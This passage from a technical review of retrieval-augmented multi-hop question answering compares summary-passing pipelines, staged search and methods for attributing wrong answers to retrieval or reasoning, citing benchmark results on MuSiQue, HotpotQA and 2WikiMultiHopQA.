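The table of seven models above also includes an answering step that sees the trace without the passages, similar to the designs of BRIEF, ReSP and the GEPA program, which pass on only summaries. The trace alone beat the passages alone in 11 of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark. An answering step without thinking gains more from the trace than from the raw text because the trace already contains most of the reasoning needed to answer.

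Supplying both the passages and the trace was better than the trace alone in 10 of the 13 combinations, and the difference depended on the quality of the traces. Qwen3-8B lost 13.3 points on HotpotQA when it had only its trace, and only 49% of its traces contained the correct answer, compared with at least 75% for the other models. Qwen3.5-4B lost 13.1 points on MuSiQue, where 61% of its traces were empty. Qwen3-14B almost always produced a trace and lost only about 2.5 points on either benchmark. Keeping the passages therefore helps mainly when the trace is poor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher without them, at 63.7 against 62.5.

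*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) tested the same choice in a pipeline that searches once for each hop. The model, Qwen3.5-9B with thinking off, first splits the question into single-hop sub-questions. For each one, it reads eight retrieved passages, copies a sentence that supports an answer, and gives the answer in a few words. A final call then receives five of the retrieved passages and a list of notes, each with a sub-question and its answer. Gu varied what this final call received, using 1,000 questions per benchmark. The first row gives F1, and the other rows give the change from it.

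| What the final step receives | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and passages | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Notes only | −4.9 | −2.5 | −8.4 |
| Passages only | −4.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| No final step (the last sub-question's answer stands) | −1.5 | −45.8 | −21.9 |

All the changes except the −0.7 are too large to be chance, according to Gu's 95% intervals. Using the notes alone lowered accuracy on every benchmark. These notes were very brief and left out the quoted sentences, so a fuller summary might lower accuracy less.

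The effect of adding notes to the passages varied more. Notes raised scores by 4.6 points on MuSiQue, where following the chain is hard, but lowered them by 1.9 points on HotpotQA. A likely reason is that when the passages already contain nearly all the gold evidence, notes add little and a wrong one can mislead the final step.

Dropping the final step did little harm on MuSiQue, where the last sub-question normally asks for the answer itself. It did severe harm on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 479 of the 1,000 questions involve a comparison. For a question about which of two directors died later, the sub-questions only look up the two dates, so without a final step to compare them, the output is a date. HotpotQA has 189 comparison questions in its test set and a correspondingly smaller loss. This design therefore needs a separate answering step, simply because no earlier step finishes the reasoning.

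Li and colleagues also compared the model's own trace with a plain list of facts. They replaced the traces of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with supporting sentences from the gold paragraphs, cut to the same length, and still gave the models all the passages. With the list, the models scored within 1.5 points of their results with the trace on HotpotQA and 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on MuSiQue. For these small models, having the right facts in one place helped about as much as their own reasoning. However, Li and colleagues chose the sentences using the benchmark's annotations, and a working system would have to find them itself.

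### Pipelines that also search more

With the same model and search program, Gu's full pipeline scored much higher than a single search followed by a single model call on two of three datasets. F1 rose from 40.7 to 59.8 on MuSiQue and from 55.4 to 78.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 75.0 to 76.5 on HotpotQA. The baseline call also writes a short line of thought before its answer, so both setups include some reasoning.

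Most of the improvement came from finding better passages. On MuSiQue, the five passages given to the final step included 81.6% of the gold evidence, against 69.3% for the single search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the figures were 97.8% and 76.6%. On HotpotQA the single search already found 94.4%, which left little to gain. Judging by the ablation, the pipeline would score about 55 on MuSiQue without the notes, and its final call would then differ from the baseline's only in its passages. About 14 of the 19 points gained therefore come from searching hop by hop, and the remaining 5 from the notes.

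The pipeline makes 3.5 to 5.3 model calls per question, depending on the benchmark, and uses about 7,000 tokens per question on MuSiQue. With it, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.8 on MuSiQue, compared with a published score of 45.7 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that read the results of a single search. On HotpotQA the two were nearly level, at 76.5 and 75.3. Gu's full system repeats the process with different plans and keeps the best-supported answer. This raised the MuSiQue score to 63.0, using 16.9 calls per question, but added only 0.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

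Search-o1 shows a similar division. Its developers tested it with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a set of questions that Google search answers incorrectly. The average exact match score was 33.9 with one search before reasoning and 41.8 when the model could search repeatedly. Adding a module that condenses retrieved pages raised it to 44.0. The module helped most on Bamboogle (4 points) and MuSiQue (3 points), and did not improve exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without the module, the model mainly read short search snippets and got full pages only when it requested them, so the two versions differ in what the model reads as well as in whether the text is condensed.

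### When searching in stages beat perfect evidence

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that models can do better by searching in steps than by receiving all the evidence at the start, which suggests that finding the evidence is not the only difficulty. They tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. Each model answered with no passages, with every gold paragraph given at once, and by searching up to five times. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer, which serves as the summary, and then chose another query or finished. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, since one chemical can have many names.

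Average accuracy was 37.2% with no passages, 69.1% with all the gold paragraphs and 80.9% with staged searching. All 11 models did better with staged searching than with the gold paragraphs, but they also wrote much more.

| Model | Accuracy, gold paragraphs (%) | Accuracy, staged search (%) | Output tokens, gold paragraphs | Output tokens, staged search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 82.0 | 10 | 449 |
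| Mistral Large | 72.6 | 75.3 | 14 | 513 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 68.1 | 84.5 | 30 | 715 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 73.3 | 86.1 | 715 | 4,309 |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 713 | 5,593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 552 | 3,525 |

The four models without thinking wrote only 10 to 30 tokens when they had the gold paragraphs, so they answered without first reasoning in writing. Staged searching let them do that reasoning, so their average gain of 15.4 points combines the benefit of stages with the benefit of reasoning at all. Results from the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that these benefits overlap, since thinking added 5.1 points with the gold paragraphs and only 1.6 with staged searching.

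The seven reasoning models are a fairer test, and they still gained 9.7 points on average. But they too wrote about six to eight times as much text in the staged condition, and repeated searches may also have found useful background that the gold paragraphs lacked. Giving the models the gold paragraphs one hop at a time, with a partial answer after each, would isolate the effect of the stages.

Staged searching also led models to answer incorrectly an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. For Mistral Large, this was 14.1%. That model also lost about 11% of the questions overall that it had answered correctly, or could have answered correctly, using the gold paragraphs, which explains why its net gain was so small.

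### Models that reason by default

A split pipeline has a higher baseline to beat when the model already thinks before every answer. When all the evidence is in the prompt, the tests above give little reason to expect more correct answers from a second call. With gpt-oss-20b, which is such a model, the separate call led by less than 2 points. Staged searches still helped reasoning models in the chemistry study, but the gain came from working in stages during the search, before any final answering step. All 11 models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the margin may be different for the strongest models of late 2026.

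The older benchmarks are also becoming less able to show a difference, because newer models know many of the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 31.0% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right without passages or a trace. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, using film questions written in March 2024. Without retrieval, Qwen2-72B, whose training data ended in June 2023, answered 24.4% correctly, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with data up to mid-2024, answered 43.9%.

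To avoid this, Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench, using a program to generate 2,869 questions from recent scientific papers in three fields. Some questions need one hop and others several, and a language model grades the answers. On the 863 questions about artificial intelligence, DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model they tested, scored 37.8% when it answered directly and 36.7% when it reasoned step by step without retrieval, so reasoning did not make up for missing facts. Plain RAG raised the score to 43.7%, and EvoReasoner, which reasons in several steps over both text and a graph of extracted facts, reached 75.7%.

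That gap is much larger than any on HotpotQA, but working in steps may not be the only cause. EvoReasoner could use the fact graph, which plain RAG could not, and it comes from the same earlier work as the tool that built the graph. Other multi-step methods did worse than plain RAG. Chain-of-Knowledge, which retrieves evidence repeatedly and uses it in the next reasoning step, scored 23.1% with DeepSeek V3.2, about 15 points below the same model answering with no passages.

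## How is a wrong answer traced to a stage, and how often was the evidence missing?

A wrong answer can mean that some of the needed evidence never reached the model, or that all of it did and the model still went wrong. The error rate is the sum of these two cases:

P(wrong) = P(missing) × P(wrong | missing) + P(present) × P(wrong | present)

P(present) is the coverage, the share of questions for which all the needed evidence reached the model, and P(missing) is the remainder.

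Suppose a pipeline answers 100 questions. For 30 of them some evidence is missing, and 27 of those answers are wrong. For the other 70 the evidence is complete, and 14 answers are wrong.

P(wrong) = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

Of the 41 wrong answers, 27 (66%) lacked evidence. Perfect retrieval would not prevent all 27, because the model also gets 20% of questions wrong when it has complete evidence. At that rate, it would still make mistakes on 6 of the 30 questions that had lacked evidence, and the total would fall from 41 to 20. Better retrieval could therefore prevent only about half of the errors. Published studies differ in whether they report the share of errors that lacked evidence, the share that better retrieval could prevent, or the error rate with complete evidence, and these figures are easy to confuse.

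### Comparing covered and uncovered questions

The easiest test requires no new model runs. For each question, a researcher checks whether the evidence was in the model's input, then compares the error rates for questions with and without it.

Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, applied this test to KET-RAG, a system that builds a graph of entities and relationships from a collection and retrieves from both the graph and the original text. They took 500 questions from each of the three standard benchmarks, and KET-RAG retrieved about 10,000 tokens of context per question. On MuSiQue, the text of the reference answer appeared somewhere in that context for 386 questions, or 77.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly, got 23.6% of all 500 questions right and 27.5% of the 386. Those figures imply this division of the error rate:

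P(wrong) = 0.228 × 0.895 + 0.772 × 0.725 = 0.204 + 0.560 = 0.764

The second part makes up 73% of the total. Zarrinkia and colleagues call these errors reasoning failures and conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

Reasoning failures include refusals as well as bad inferences. The model answered "I don't know" to 52% of the 500 questions. Even if it refused every uncovered question that it didn't get right, at least 158 refusals came from covered questions, which is over half of the 280 reasoning failures. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because the context can contain the answer's text without supporting the answer.

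The Ardell question shows how searching for the answer's text can misjudge whether the evidence was retrieved. None of the three gold passages contains "56", so the test would count the evidence as missing even if the system had retrieved all of them. The test would also wrongly count the evidence as present if the system retrieved nothing useful but one unrelated passage mentioned a Route 56.

Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which requires the context to contain the bridge entities as well as the answer. Coverage fell from 77.2% to 69.4% on MuSiQue and from 81.0% to 66.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 8B model's reasoning failures fell from 73% to 64% of its errors on MuSiQue and from 80% to 58% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They made up 46.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the only one of six model-benchmark combinations in which missing evidence accounted for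 most errors. Even this check tests only whether names appear, so a context could mention both Corran Steel and Ilse Maren without stating that she founded it.

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) used the benchmarks' own labels to check for evidence, counting it as present only if the system had kept every gold paragraph. In that system, GPT-4o splits the question into smaller ones, picks relevant paragraphs from the 10 or 20 supplied with it, and then looks again for any it overlooked. The evidence was complete for 37.1% of wrong answers on HotpotQA, 32.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53.6% on MuSiQue.

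Nahid and Rafiei define these percentages inconsistently. Their text gives them as the share of wrong answers that had complete evidence, P(present | wrong), but a table caption gives them as the error rate on questions with complete evidence, P(wrong | present). The MuSiQue counts fit the text's definition, since 97 of the 181 wrong answers (53.6%) had complete evidence. Their other figures imply that the remaining 84 wrong answers came from the 99 questions with incomplete evidence, of which GPT-4o answered 15 correctly.

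Those 15 correct answers show that P(wrong | missing), the probability of a wrong answer when evidence is missing, is less than 1. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o correctly answered 42.6% of the questions with incomplete evidence. The model may have learned the missing fact in training, or the benchmark may have labelled a paragraph as needed when the question could be answered without it.

### Swapping in the gold evidence

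Questions whose evidence is hard to find tend to have more hops, and a model would probably do worse on them even with complete evidence. Comparing accuracy on covered and uncovered questions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of missing evidence. Changing the evidence while keeping the questions the same avoids this problem.

Nahid and Rafiei also ran GPT-4o with only the gold evidence. Its F1 on MuSiQue was 50.9, compared with 41.8 when it read the evidence PRISM selected and 29.4 when it read all 20 paragraphs. On HotpotQA the three scores were 77.8, 67.0 and 58.3. The full set includes the gold paragraphs, so the model scored lowest even though no evidence was missing. Distractors and extra text lowered the MuSiQue score by 21.5 points.

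Even with perfect evidence, GPT-4o's F1 score was 49 points below the maximum. Faulty reasoning explains only part of that gap, because F1 also penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, and GPT-4o saw no examples of the short answers the benchmark expects.

Liao and colleagues measured how answers change when a retriever discards some of the gold evidence. For 1,000 questions per benchmark, they ranked the paragraphs that came with each question, kept the top five, and compared the answers with those of a matched model that saw every paragraph. The F1 changes below are on a scale of 0 to 1.

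| Benchmark | Questions with all gold paragraphs in the top five | F1 change, all questions | F1 change, evidence complete | F1 change, evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.8% | −0.019 | +0.002 | −0.408 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7% | −0.104 | +0.014 | −0.280 |
| MuSiQue | 31.3% | −0.132 | +0.065 | −0.222 |

The overall change is the average of the last two columns, weighted by coverage. For MuSiQue this is 0.313 × 0.065 + 0.687 × (−0.222) = −0.132. The shorter context helped when all the gold paragraphs survived, and the loss came entirely from questions where at least one was dropped, so the negative total doesn't show that a shorter context itself hurts the model.

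Average recall, the mean share of gold paragraphs retrieved, can hide how often the evidence is incomplete. On MuSiQue, the top five results contained 65.1% of the gold paragraphs on average, but the complete set for only 31.3% of questions. If a search finds only passages 1 and 2 of the three needed for the Ardell question, recall is 67%, but those passages aren't enough to work out the age.

To confirm that the missing paragraphs caused the loss, Liao and colleagues edited the five-paragraph inputs without retraining the model. When they replaced distractors with the missing gold paragraphs, F1 on the affected MuSiQue questions rose from 0.326 to 0.610, closing about 42% of the gap to a perfect score. On HotpotQA it rose from 0.390 to 0.804. When they instead replaced one gold paragraph in a complete set, F1 fell by between 0.269 and 0.406, depending on the benchmark.

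Training a better ranker on the benchmark's labels recovered much of the loss. It raised the share of MuSiQue questions with complete evidence in the top five from 31.3% to 68.8%. With this ranker, F1 was 0.596, slightly above the 0.568 of the model that read all the paragraphs.

### Judging each hop

The tests so far treat a question as a whole, so they cannot show which hop failed. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) checked every hop separately in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. In their pipeline, GPT-4.1-mini writes one sub-question at a time, and BM25, a standard word-matching search, retrieves three passages for each.

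MuSiQue comes with a sub-question for every hop. For each sub-question, a second call to GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages retrieved so far contained the needed fact. This judge was given the sub-question and the passages, but not the expected answer. On 200 hops that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 92% of the time, and it was stricter in 12 of the 16 disagreements.

Across 6,404 hops from 2,417 questions, the judge found the needed fact 49.1% of the time. The rate fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 18.5% at the fourth, since later searches build on earlier ones. A plain search for the expected answer's text would have given an overall rate of 59.8%.

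Mo and colleagues then combined the judge's verdicts with the gold labels, which were available for 6,401 of the hops.

| Outcome at a hop | Hops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the gold passage is absent | 1,962 | 30.7% |
| Extraction failure: the gold passage is there, but the judge does not find the fact | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Fact present | 2,690 | 42.0% |

Mo and colleagues use "extraction failure" to mean that the passage does not state the fact, although the term suggests that the model overlooked it. In one example, the sub-question asks where Trey Parker was born, but the passage mentions him only as a creator of *South Park*. For 97.7% of the extraction failures on MuSiQue, they found no passage in the collection that stated the fact. More than a third of MuSiQue's sub-questions are in a shorthand derived from triples, such as "Green, performer", and a passage can mention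 both entities in a triple without stating how they are related. Many of these failures are therefore gaps in the benchmark's evidence, and some may come from an overly strict judge.

The frequency of extraction failures also depends on when a gold passage counts as retrieved. For the 27.3% figure, it counts if it is among the passages the search has accumulated. If it must have come back at the hop in question, only 598 hops qualify as extraction failures, or about 9%. Extraction failures then make up about 18% of the hops that lack their fact, instead of 47%.

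The two kinds of failure respond differently to more searching. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier on the judge's verdicts to flag hops whose fact seemed to be missing, then searched again at those hops. Where the gold passage had been absent, adding three passages found with a rephrased sub-question raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and choosing the best three of 20 candidates raised it by 25.3. Where the gold passage was already there, accuracy fell by 0.5 points, as one would expect if the collection does not contain the fact.

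A missing fact at one hop does not always make the final answer wrong. The pipeline got 52.9% of questions right when the classifier flagged one hop as missing its fact, and it still got 31.3% wrong when no hops were flagged. The classifier makes mistakes, and GPT-4.1-mini can sometimes supply a fact from memory.

A pipeline can also run this kind of check before it answers. In *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), a model turns the question into a checklist of required findings and compares it with the evidence so far. Any item without support becomes the subject of the next search, for up to three rounds. The system uses a checklist instead of a summary because a fluent summary tends to hide gaps. For the Ardell question, the checklist after one search might show the builder, the opening date and the founder as confirmed and the founder's date of birth as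 missing.

With Llama-3-8B in every role, allowing three rounds instead of one raised F1 on HotpotQA from 0.398 to 0.447. Missing evidence probably caused some of the errors that the extra rounds removed. But the same model also decides when a checklist item is confirmed, and it might misread a passage, so the checklist is only as reliable as those decisions.

### Why the studies disagree

Zarrinkia and colleagues attribute most errors to reasoning, but Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, found nearly the reverse on the same benchmark, MuSiQue. They tested A-RAG, an agent in which GPT-4o-mini decides what to search for next, on 1,000 questions. It got 551 wrong, and in 382 of those cases (69%) its searches missed at least one gold paragraph.

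The table gives percentages in the order HotpotQA / 2WikiMultiHopQA / MuSiQue. A dash means that the study did not report a comparable figure.

| Study | Answering model | What counts as "present" | Evidence present | Wrong answers with evidence present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarrinkia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The answer's text appears in the context | 90.8 / 81.0 / 77.2 | 84 / 80 / 73 |
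| Zarrinkia and colleagues, stricter check | Llama-3.1-8B | The answer and the bridge entities appear in the context | 88.2 / 66.0 / 69.4 | 79 / 58 / 64 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Every gold paragraph is in the top five | 94.8 / 59.7 / 31.3 | – |
| Nahid and Rafiei | GPT-4o | The system kept every gold paragraph | – | 37 / 33 / 54 |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | The search retrieved every gold paragraph | – | – / – / 9 |
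| Mo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | The gold passage is there and a judge finds the fact (per hop) | – / – / 42.0 | – |

The 9% for Wei and colleagues is a low estimate because they put another 21% of the wrong answers into two categories that don't depend on the evidence: refusals, and answers that the grading model rejected even though they contain the reference text.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having the evidence. Retrieval can return the answer's text without the rest of the chain, so the loosest definition gives the highest coverage and the most errors attributed to reasoning. But definitions alone can't explain the whole range. On MuSiQue, with the stricter check by Zarrinkia and colleagues, the evidence was still present in 64% of errors, compared with 9% for A-RAG.

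The amount and source of the retrieved text also affect how often the evidence is missing. Retrieving more text turns some errors with missing evidence into errors with the evidence present. KET-RAG gave the model about 10,000 tokens, which makes the answer likely to be present but harder for a small model to find. A-RAG retrieved about 5,000 tokens per MuSiQue question. PRISM had the easiest search, because it chose only from the 10 or 20 paragraphs that come with each question, which always include the gold ones.

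A stronger answering model has the opposite effect. In the invented example above, if a better model cuts the error rate on questions with complete evidence from 20% to 10%, the total falls from 41 wrong answers to 34. The share that lacked evidence rises from 66% to 79%, although retrieval has not changed.

Zarrinkia and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the model restate the question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graph databases, and then trace each unknown through the context. Given the same retrieved text, Llama-3.3-70B answered 53.2% of the covered MuSiQue questions correctly with this prompt and 40.3% without it, while the plain 8B model answered 27.5%. Reasoning failures fell to 64% of errors, from 73% for the 8B model.

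More hops make complete evidence less likely, because the search has to succeed at every hop. In Wei and colleagues' test of A-RAG, the share of wrong answers with a missing gold paragraph rose from 62% at two hops to 73% at three and 81% at four. But longer chains are also harder to reason through, so extra hops do not always raise the share of errors with missing evidence. PRISM had complete evidence for a larger share of its wrong answers on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, where most questions take two hops.

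These shares don't transfer to other pipelines. They come from one retriever paired with one model on one set of questions, and changing any of the three can reverse which stage looks worse.

### Can a test find a fault whose location is known?

A diagnosis is hard to check when the true cause is unknown, so Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) caused the failures themselves in *When Failures Propagate*. Their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, starts from a question that an agent answers correctly. They damage the evidence at one hop and let the agent continue, choosing its own later searches. If the final answer is wrong, a diagnostic method has to name the damaged hop.

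In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered three-hop MuSiQue questions. Pothuru and colleagues removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of cases, which left only 100 failures to diagnose. The table shows how often each method identified the right hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (36) | Fault at hop 3 (21) |
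|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model reads the whole record | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Repair one hop, keep the others | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always name hop 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage method looks for the words of the final answer in each hop's passages and picks the earliest hop with too few of them. In a multi-hop question, the early passages rarely contain the final answer, even when retrieval works. For example, a passage that identifies Thom Yorke as Radiohead's singer may not give his birthday, so the method would pick hop 1 wherever the failure occurred. It picked hop 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. Its score of 0.91 at hop 1 is therefore not evidence that it can locate the failing hop, and a rule that always picks hop 1 does better.

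This is a weakness of looking for the final answer at every hop. Pothuru and colleagues note that looking for each hop's own fact might behave differently. Mo and colleagues' judge does this, but nobody has yet run it on faults whose location is known.

The language model that read the record did about as well as guessing among the three hops, which would score 0.33. It named hop 3 in a third of the failures with a fault at hop 1 and a third of those with a fault at hop 2, so some of its success at hop 3 may come from a tendency to name that hop.

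The repair method reruns the search for one hop on undamaged text, leaves the other hops unchanged, and generates a new answer. If the new answer is correct, the method attributes the error to that hop. However, it can miss the hop where an error began. In the Ardell example, suppose a fault led the agent to mistake the later chairman for the founder and search for the chairman's birth date. Correcting only the founder's name would leave the chairman's birth date as the only one available, so the answer would probably still be wrong.

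A fourth method repairs a hop and then lets the agent redo everything after it. Pothuru and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, using subtler faults made by changing a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage. The method identified the right hop for 92% of faults at hop 1 but only 14% at hop 2. It tries hop 1 first, and redoing the search from there also replaces the damaged passage at hop 2, so the answer often comes out right and the method stops at hop 1. For the same hop 2 faults, repairing a single hop scored 0.59 and the language model 0.49, a difference that could easily be chance with 51 failures.

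In one case from Pothuru and colleagues, the methods disagreed about which hop caused the error. The question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. The chain runs from Indonesia to East Timor to Francisco Guterres. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at hop 2, and the agent answered that the president's name was not provided. The coverage method and the method that redoes later hops both picked hop 1, the language model picked hop 3, and only the single-hop repair picked hop 2, where the error had been inserted.

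All four methods had access to the reference answer, which a working system would not have. The sample was small and uneven, with the failures at hops 1, 2 and 3 coming from 22, 18 and 10 different questions. These sets had limited overlap, so the scores do not show how the same question becomes harder to diagnose as the fault moves later. Pothuru and colleagues also ran no control in which the agent restarted with undamaged evidence, so some failures may have been ordinary variation between runs.

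### When a record of decisions changes the diagnosis

Sorting wrong answers by whether the gold passages were retrieved avoids having to identify which hop failed, but the result can still depend on what the system writes down. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem while studying why passages go missing. The retriever may be unable to return a passage for any query, or the agent may never send a query that would return it, which they call search drift. For example, when asked who married the publisher of the newspaper *The North Star*, A-RAG settled on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and searched for his wife. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the passage about his marriage was in the collection.

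To measure drift, Wei and colleagues kept the retriever, collection and model the same and added a list of open sub-questions. The agent marks a sub-question as resolved when it judges the evidence sufficient, and it answers when none remain open or the search budget runs out. Any extra gold passage this version finds must be one the retriever could already return. The table shows how they classified the wrong answers on the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions.

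| Cause of the wrong answer | A-RAG | A-RAG with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Disputed grading | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

With the list, reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of all failures. Wei and colleagues warn that some of the rise comes from how they assigned causes. They count a reasoning error when the agent marks an item as resolved while its evidence is still missing. Plain A-RAG keeps no such list, so they count the same mistake as missing evidence.

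Suppose two systems both fail to find Ilse Maren's birth date, use the chairman's instead, and answer 49. The error counts as missing evidence for the system without a list. It counts as a reasoning error for the system with a list, because that system marked "founder's date of birth" as resolved, even though both systems read the same passages.

The same rule makes the fall in missing evidence hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues do not say how many of the 138 reasoning errors also lacked a gold passage. The number of failures with missing evidence therefore fell from 382 to somewhere between 234 (if none did) and 372 (if all did). The refusals add more uncertainty, because they nearly doubled and an agent often gives up when it cannot find something. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2% by the grading model's verdict, so the list probably helped the search to some extent. However, an accuracy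 of 50.2% implies 498 wrong answers, while the breakdown has 533. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but do not explain it.

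## How does the reasoning step come to state things the passages do not support?

An unsupported inference is a statement in the summary or answer that the given passages neither state nor imply, whether or not it is true. For example, Ilse Maren's correct date of birth is unsupported if no passage contains it, but a wrong date that the summary copies from a passage is supported.

Missing evidence makes unsupported statements more likely because the reasoning step has a gap to fill, but they also appear when every gold passage is in the input. The Ardell question can illustrate six ways they arise.

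| Route | What happens | Line in the summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a passage | Passage 3 is in the input, but the model misses it. | "The passages do not give Maren's date of birth." | None, or a guess |
| Binding the wrong entity | The model takes the chairman in passage 4 for the founder. | "The founder was born on 2 May 1881." | 49 |
| Filling a gap from memory | Passage 3 is missing, and the model supplies a date of its own. | "Maren was born on 9 January 1879." | 52 |
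| Treating a hint as a statement | In place of passage 2, the search found "Ilse Maren ran Corran Steel in its early years." | "Maren founded Corran Steel." | 56 |
| Settling a hop too early | The model notes the year of birth and moves on without the day and month. | "Born in 1874, she was 57 in March 1931." | 57 |
| Carrying a mistake forward | The first summary names the chairman as founder, so the second search looks for his date of birth. | "The founder was born on 2 May 1881." | 49 |

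The answer alone does not identify the route, since two routes lead to 49. The hint leads to the correct answer, so exact match would give it full marks. In the last row, the second summary accurately copies the date from passage 4. Its only error is the word "founder", which came from an earlier call.

### Overlooking a passage or failing to combine two

A model that has both gold passages for a two-hop question may fail to notice one of them, or it may notice both and fail to connect them. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to tell these failures apart by giving five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 18 passages per question, two of them gold, and moving the gold passages within and between three blocks of six. The main test used 1,246 MuSiQue questions, scored by exact match.

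Moving the gold passages within a block changed the score by 1.9 points on average, while moving them to another block changed it by 8.3. Ministral-8B scored 29.7 with both passages in the first block and 18.7 with both in the middle block. With one passage in each, it scored 21.5, below the 24.2 average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because the passage the model is least likely to pick out limits performance on the whole chain.

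The name slightly overstates the result. Suppose a model notices a passage in the first block with probability f and one in the middle block with probability m, and connects two noticed passages with probability s. If it notices each passage independently, the three scores are s × f², s × m² and s × f × m. The score for the split pair is then the geometric mean of the other two:

√(29.7 × 18.7) ≈ 23.6

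If the weaker position alone decided the outcome, the score would be 18.7. Ministral scored 21.5, about halfway between that and the score expected if the two positions had independent effects. The badly placed passage therefore lowered the score more than it would have if the effects were independent, but the well-placed one still helped.

To separate failures to notice the relevant facts from failures to connect them, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that named the two gold passages by number. On MuSiQue, this raised every model's score, by 1.7 to 7.3 points when the passages were in the first block and by 4.8 to 11.5 points when they were in the last. They conclude that the models can connect facts but often overlook them. They point out that the instruction cuts the candidates from 18 passages to two, which may also make connecting easier, so the gain is an upper limit on the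 effect of overlooking.

Another of their tests suggests that connecting is a large problem in itself. On exact match, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.3 with all 18 passages and scored 40.5 with only the two gold ones, so it still got about 60% of the answers wrong when there was almost nothing to overlook. More lenient scoring would add an estimated 8 to 15 points, but about half the answers would still be wrong.

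Thinking before answering reduced the problem. Qwen3-8B with thinking on did about as well with the distractors as without them, and it kept its accuracy when the added instruction named the wrong passages. Qwen2.5-14B, which does not think first, dropped from 41.6 to 28.0 in a similar test on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The thinking model still gained 2.6 to 5.3 points when the instruction named the right passages, so it must have been missing some evidence without it. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models of late 2026.

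### Taking the wrong entity

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *REALHOP* that models follow a wrong entity to a complete but wrong answer. They rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added rival paths that each reach a different answer through a similar but incorrect relation. In their example, the question is about a manuscript by a man's son, and the passages also describe one by his nephew, displayed in a different museum. The chairman in passage 4 of the Ardell example is the same kind of rival.

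Three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) answered 86% to 89% of the original questions correctly and 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt ones. Between 64% and 70% of their wrong answers on the rebuilt questions exactly matched the answer at the end of a planned rival path. So in most of these errors, the models had chosen a wrong but plausible person or thing and followed that path to its end.

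Older models did this far more often. On 73 of the questions, with invented names, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.5% without rivals to 16.4% after Tao and colleagues added them. With the same change, the average score fell from 58.8% to 19.5% for six older models and from 93.0% to 82.8% for the three recent ones.

Longer documents make the task harder still. In another version, Tao and colleagues scattered the true and rival paths through documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of those questions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the other 14 models between 26% and 55%. These are stress tests, and ordinary collections will rarely contain a complete rival for every hop.

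A type check would not help with the Ardell question, since the founder and the chairman are both people. They differ in their relation to the firm, which is one word in each passage.

### Errors in the chain itself

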